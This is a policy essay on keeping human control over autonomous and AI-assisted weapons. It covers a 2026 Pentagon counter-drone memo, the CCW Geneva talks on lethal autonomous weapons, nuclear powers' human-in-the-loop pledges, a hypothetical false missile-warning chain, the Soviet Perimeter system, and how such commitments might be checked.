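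A memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 makes it harder for reviewers to delay or reject requests. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises its rules. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change has created a new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force.

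Troops without these weapons may die in drone attacks, so there is good reason to move quickly, and an official who blocks a weapon should have to explain why. But the summary does not mention a signed explanation from an official who approves one. If approval requires no explanation, an official who is unsure has a personal reason to approve. The Pentagon could correct this by requiring signed reasons for approvals too, and sending them to the investigators if the weapon later kills the wrong people.

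## Limits on delegation in the Geneva talks and in nuclear policy

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive most of its own rules on autonomous weapons. A government would find an international agreement harder to drop, and states have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing one. The nuclear powers have separately promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Both efforts focus on who decides to attack, but at Minab people made that decision based on mistaken information.

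### A treaty that any member can block

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause excessive suffering. Its detailed rules are in protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. The law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons, but countries have not agreed on a protocol for them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

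The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups accuse some states of "weaponizing" this rule. The argument for the rule is that a treaty without the main military powers would leave out the armies most likely to use these weapons. In 1997, governments frustrated with the CCW's rules on landmines negotiated a ban outside it. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

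### What the experts agreed on

The convention's expert group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a set of "elements of an instrument", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The elements could become a treaty or remain voluntary guidelines. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the group's working draft from the previous December. (The initials stand for Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems.)

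The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, and make sure that people can switch it off in time. A weapon should also be unable to change its mission significantly without human intervention, even through learning. These limits are more concrete than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". An investigator could use them to ask the commander in the farming district why he had set the limits at 40 munitions, three days and the whole district.

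Under the draft, states and individuals remain accountable for their decisions because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States must have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may violate the law of armed conflict, and to take appropriate action. A military could meet this requirement by holding an inquiry even if its commanders then withheld the report, as happened after Minab. It could also avoid an inquiry by claiming that a wrongful attack was caused by a malfunction and broke no law.

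The convention's 1996 protocol on landmines requires states to impose criminal penalties on people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. The December draft repeats that protocol's general duty to "prevent and suppress" violations but leaves out the penalties. Including them would not have exposed the commander to prosecution, since he did not kill anyone wilfully, but they would apply to an officer who deliberately sent autonomous weapons against civilians.

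The experts weakened the text further before adopting it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other countries insisted on changes. The final version drops references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, adds that American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that people review AI-selected targets before an attack.

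Neither account lists the duty to investigate among the deletions, and the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the final text includes measures on responsibility and accountability. But an investigator who cannot trace how a weapon selected its target has much less evidence with which to question the people who used it.

The American objection to the wording on human control has some merit. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation said in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that existing law does not require and that countries interpret differently. The delegation wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and practical measures instead. However, American diplomats reportedly helped to remove one such measure, reviewing a target before an attack. The Pentagon's own phrase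 is also no clearer than the one they rejected.

A United Nations transcript records in den Bosch explaining, shortly before the group adopted the report, that its definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon seems to fall outside the definition if it attacks only a particular formation that the people planning the attack have picked out, but it falls inside if they have chosen only a class of targets and the weapon decides which ones to attack.

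The munitions in the farming district would therefore meet this definition. Maven and Lavender would not, because a person approves each target, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds. A protocol based on the definition would leave the targeting in Gaza and at Minab to existing law.

### The November conference

The convention's Review Conference, held every five years, ended in Geneva on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews reported that the group can also recommend whether the result should be legally binding. The conference president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

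According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian report based on *The Guardian*'s coverage, more than 100 countries wanted new law. China, Ukraine and Iran were among those that supported a protocol or were open to one. The United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately dragging out the talks and said the American delegation was looking for a statement that everyone could accept.

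Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Russia also told the preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that states should choose their own methods of control. But existing law does not settle how much risk of killing civilians a commander may accept when using a weapon that chooses its own targets. A protocol would not settle this either unless states agreed on something more specific than "judgement and control".

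The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to begin negotiating a binding instrument immediately. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had welcomed the draft elements as reflecting agreement among the parties, but two of the most powerful parties then removed some of those elements.

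The same countries can do so again in 2028, because the consensus rule still applies. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to hold discussions would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, as supporters of a landmine ban did. It would give its members a standard to enforce against their own officers, but it would not bind countries that stayed out.

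### What the nuclear powers have promised

The CCW covers only conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects governments' separate statements on nuclear weapons.

| Who | When | What they said people would control | Does it mention informing the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
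| Presidents Biden and Xi | November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| China | November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with people taking ultimate responsibility | No |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
| United States | May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions, with a human in the loop "in all cases" | Yes |

Russia said in 2026 that human involvement and judgement are decisive in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged other nuclear powers to endorse it. The association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though this could mean standing orders to officers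 rather than a machine.

None of these statements is a treaty. The joint American, British and French commitment appeared in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and any of the three governments could abandon it without breaking international law. The American commitment has, however, lasted from the Biden administration into the second Trump administration.

In Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the existing principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". The section attaches no penalty to this policy, and the principle covers only the execution of a decision, not the warnings and advice that inform it.

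The Senate committee's draft 2027 defence bill included a clause on launching nuclear weapons, but the bill had not become law by early December. Such a clause would add little to Section 1638 unless it forbade something and covered both the launch and the software that informs the president.

The American, British and French wording is wider because it includes "informing" the decision. But nobody has said which actions are critical to informing it, so a government could apply the phrase only to the final briefing, or to every program that filters satellite data. The usual test for a human in the loop is that a person approves each action. This makes sense for firing a weapon, but it leaves unclear what a person must do when software estimates whether an attack has begun.

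### How a false warning could pass through human hands

A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. A president who wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them may have only a few minutes to decide, because detection, briefing and launch take up much of the flight time. In the following invented sequence, a person acts at every stage after the first alert.

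| Minute | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistakes reflections for launches and rates an attack as highly likely | |
| 3 | Ranks other intelligence by how well it fits an attack | A duty officer checks that the computers are working and passes on the warning |
| 6 | Summarises the evidence | Commanders find the summary consistent and tell the president |
| 9 | Proposes three ways to respond | Advisers discuss the three options |
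| 12 | | The president chooses one, and officers carry it out |

The president made the decision and officers carried it out, so the government could claim to have kept its promise. But the commanders found the evidence consistent because the software had already sorted it around the false alarm. They were relying on each other and on one source, as the reviewers at Minab did. The three options might not have included waiting. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) expects AI to shorten the time for human judgement and warns that it could give commanders lists of options that leave out creative alternatives. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

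A separate source of evidence matters more than another person looking at the same screen, because even a system that rarely gives false alarms can be wrong most of the times it reports an attack. Suppose that on each day of a severe crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and that the system never misses a real attack. Over a million such days, it would report about 100 real attacks and 1,000 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

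A radar might also never miss a real attack but give a false alarm on one day in 100. If its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the two would raise a false alarm together on only about 10 of the million days. A double alarm would then be real about 91 percent of the time. If the same program interprets both sets of data, one fault could affect both, and that figure could be much closer to 9 percent. Petrov was in a better position than the commanders in the table because he knew that the ground radars had detected nothing.

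After a false alarm that did not lead to war, an inquiry would struggle to blame anyone in the table. The officer followed procedure, the commanders reported what they saw, and the president relied on them. Those who let one program sort all the evidence would have the most to explain.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand, so that its forces could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders before they could give the order. The best-documented part is a set of command missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, they would have broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces. The Soviet military tested the system in 1984 and brought it into service the following year. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was still on duty.

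It is less certain how the decision to launch would have worked. The most detailed account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems and later described Perimeter to American researchers and journalists.

1. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, which gave permission in advance.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
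3. The system would check whether it could still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch the command missiles.

David Hoffman, an American journalist who interviewed Yarynich, reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but rejected it, though many popular accounts describe the system as fully automatic. No public evidence shows that Russia has since removed the officers, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out if it had.

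If Yarynich was right, Perimeter would satisfy most of today's pledges, because leaders activated it and officers made the final decision. But those officers would have known little except that the sensors had detected explosions and that Moscow was silent. One could argue that even the automatic version would have qualified, since a leader would have chosen in advance when it should launch. The December draft in Geneva ruled out a similar argument for conventional weapons by counting a weapon as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, but the nuclear pledges contain no equivalent provision.

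### Whether some automation would make nuclear war less likely

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safety measure. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that the Soviet Union would retaliate even if he died. Without it, he might have felt he had to launch before any missiles landed. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the leader trusting the system enough to wait. It also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, since a secret system could not deter an American attack.

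The American nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed considering an AI system with response decisions that people had made in advance. Their concern about time is reasonable, but missile submarines address it without giving software the decision. An enemy would struggle to find them all, so a president could wait until after an attack to respond. British prime ministers leave sealed letters on such submarines with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. A submarine commander could spend days checking whether that had happened, but a bunker crew expecting warheads to arrive could not.

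The case for using AI to analyse warnings is stronger. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can compare data from more sensors than a person can. If it cut five minutes of analysis to one, the president would have four more minutes to think. Engineers could also design it to check for innocent explanations, such as sunlight on clouds, and to show officers the evidence against an attack.

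However, militaries do not necessarily give the time saved to the person making the decision. Maven sped up the preparation of targets at Central Command, yet planners had to approve them in a rush. Faster analysis would therefore make a mistaken launch less likely only if the procedure reserved the extra minutes for checking. One program should also analyse the satellite data and another the radar data, even if combining them would be faster.

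### Can anyone check these promises?

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer questioned a computer's assessment. An inspector who examined the software could not be sure that the military would still be using the same version a week later. No nuclear power is likely to show a rival how warnings would reach its leaders, because the rival could then disrupt those warnings. Even the existence of Perimeter became widely known in the West only in the 1990s.

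Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. An official who signs a report makes a claim that an auditor can test, though reports could be false or vague. The Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice, so an international audit looks unlikely soon.

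None of the nuclear pledges specifies a consequence for breaking it. If an American or Chinese leader let software make the decision to use nuclear weapons, the other country could protest or suspend talks, but the 2024 statement did not create a body to hear its complaint. If voters or a legislature found out that a leader had weakened human control in peacetime, they could punish that leader.

Congress could do more than foreign governments, because it can question American officials in secret and withhold funding. It could require the defence secretary to list every AI program that contributes to nuclear warnings and to name the officer who approved each one. It could also require the military to test crews, without telling them, with false alarms like the one in 1983, and to report how many crews passed the alarms on as real. The defence secretary would then have to explain a poor result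 to a committee that could refuse to fund the software.
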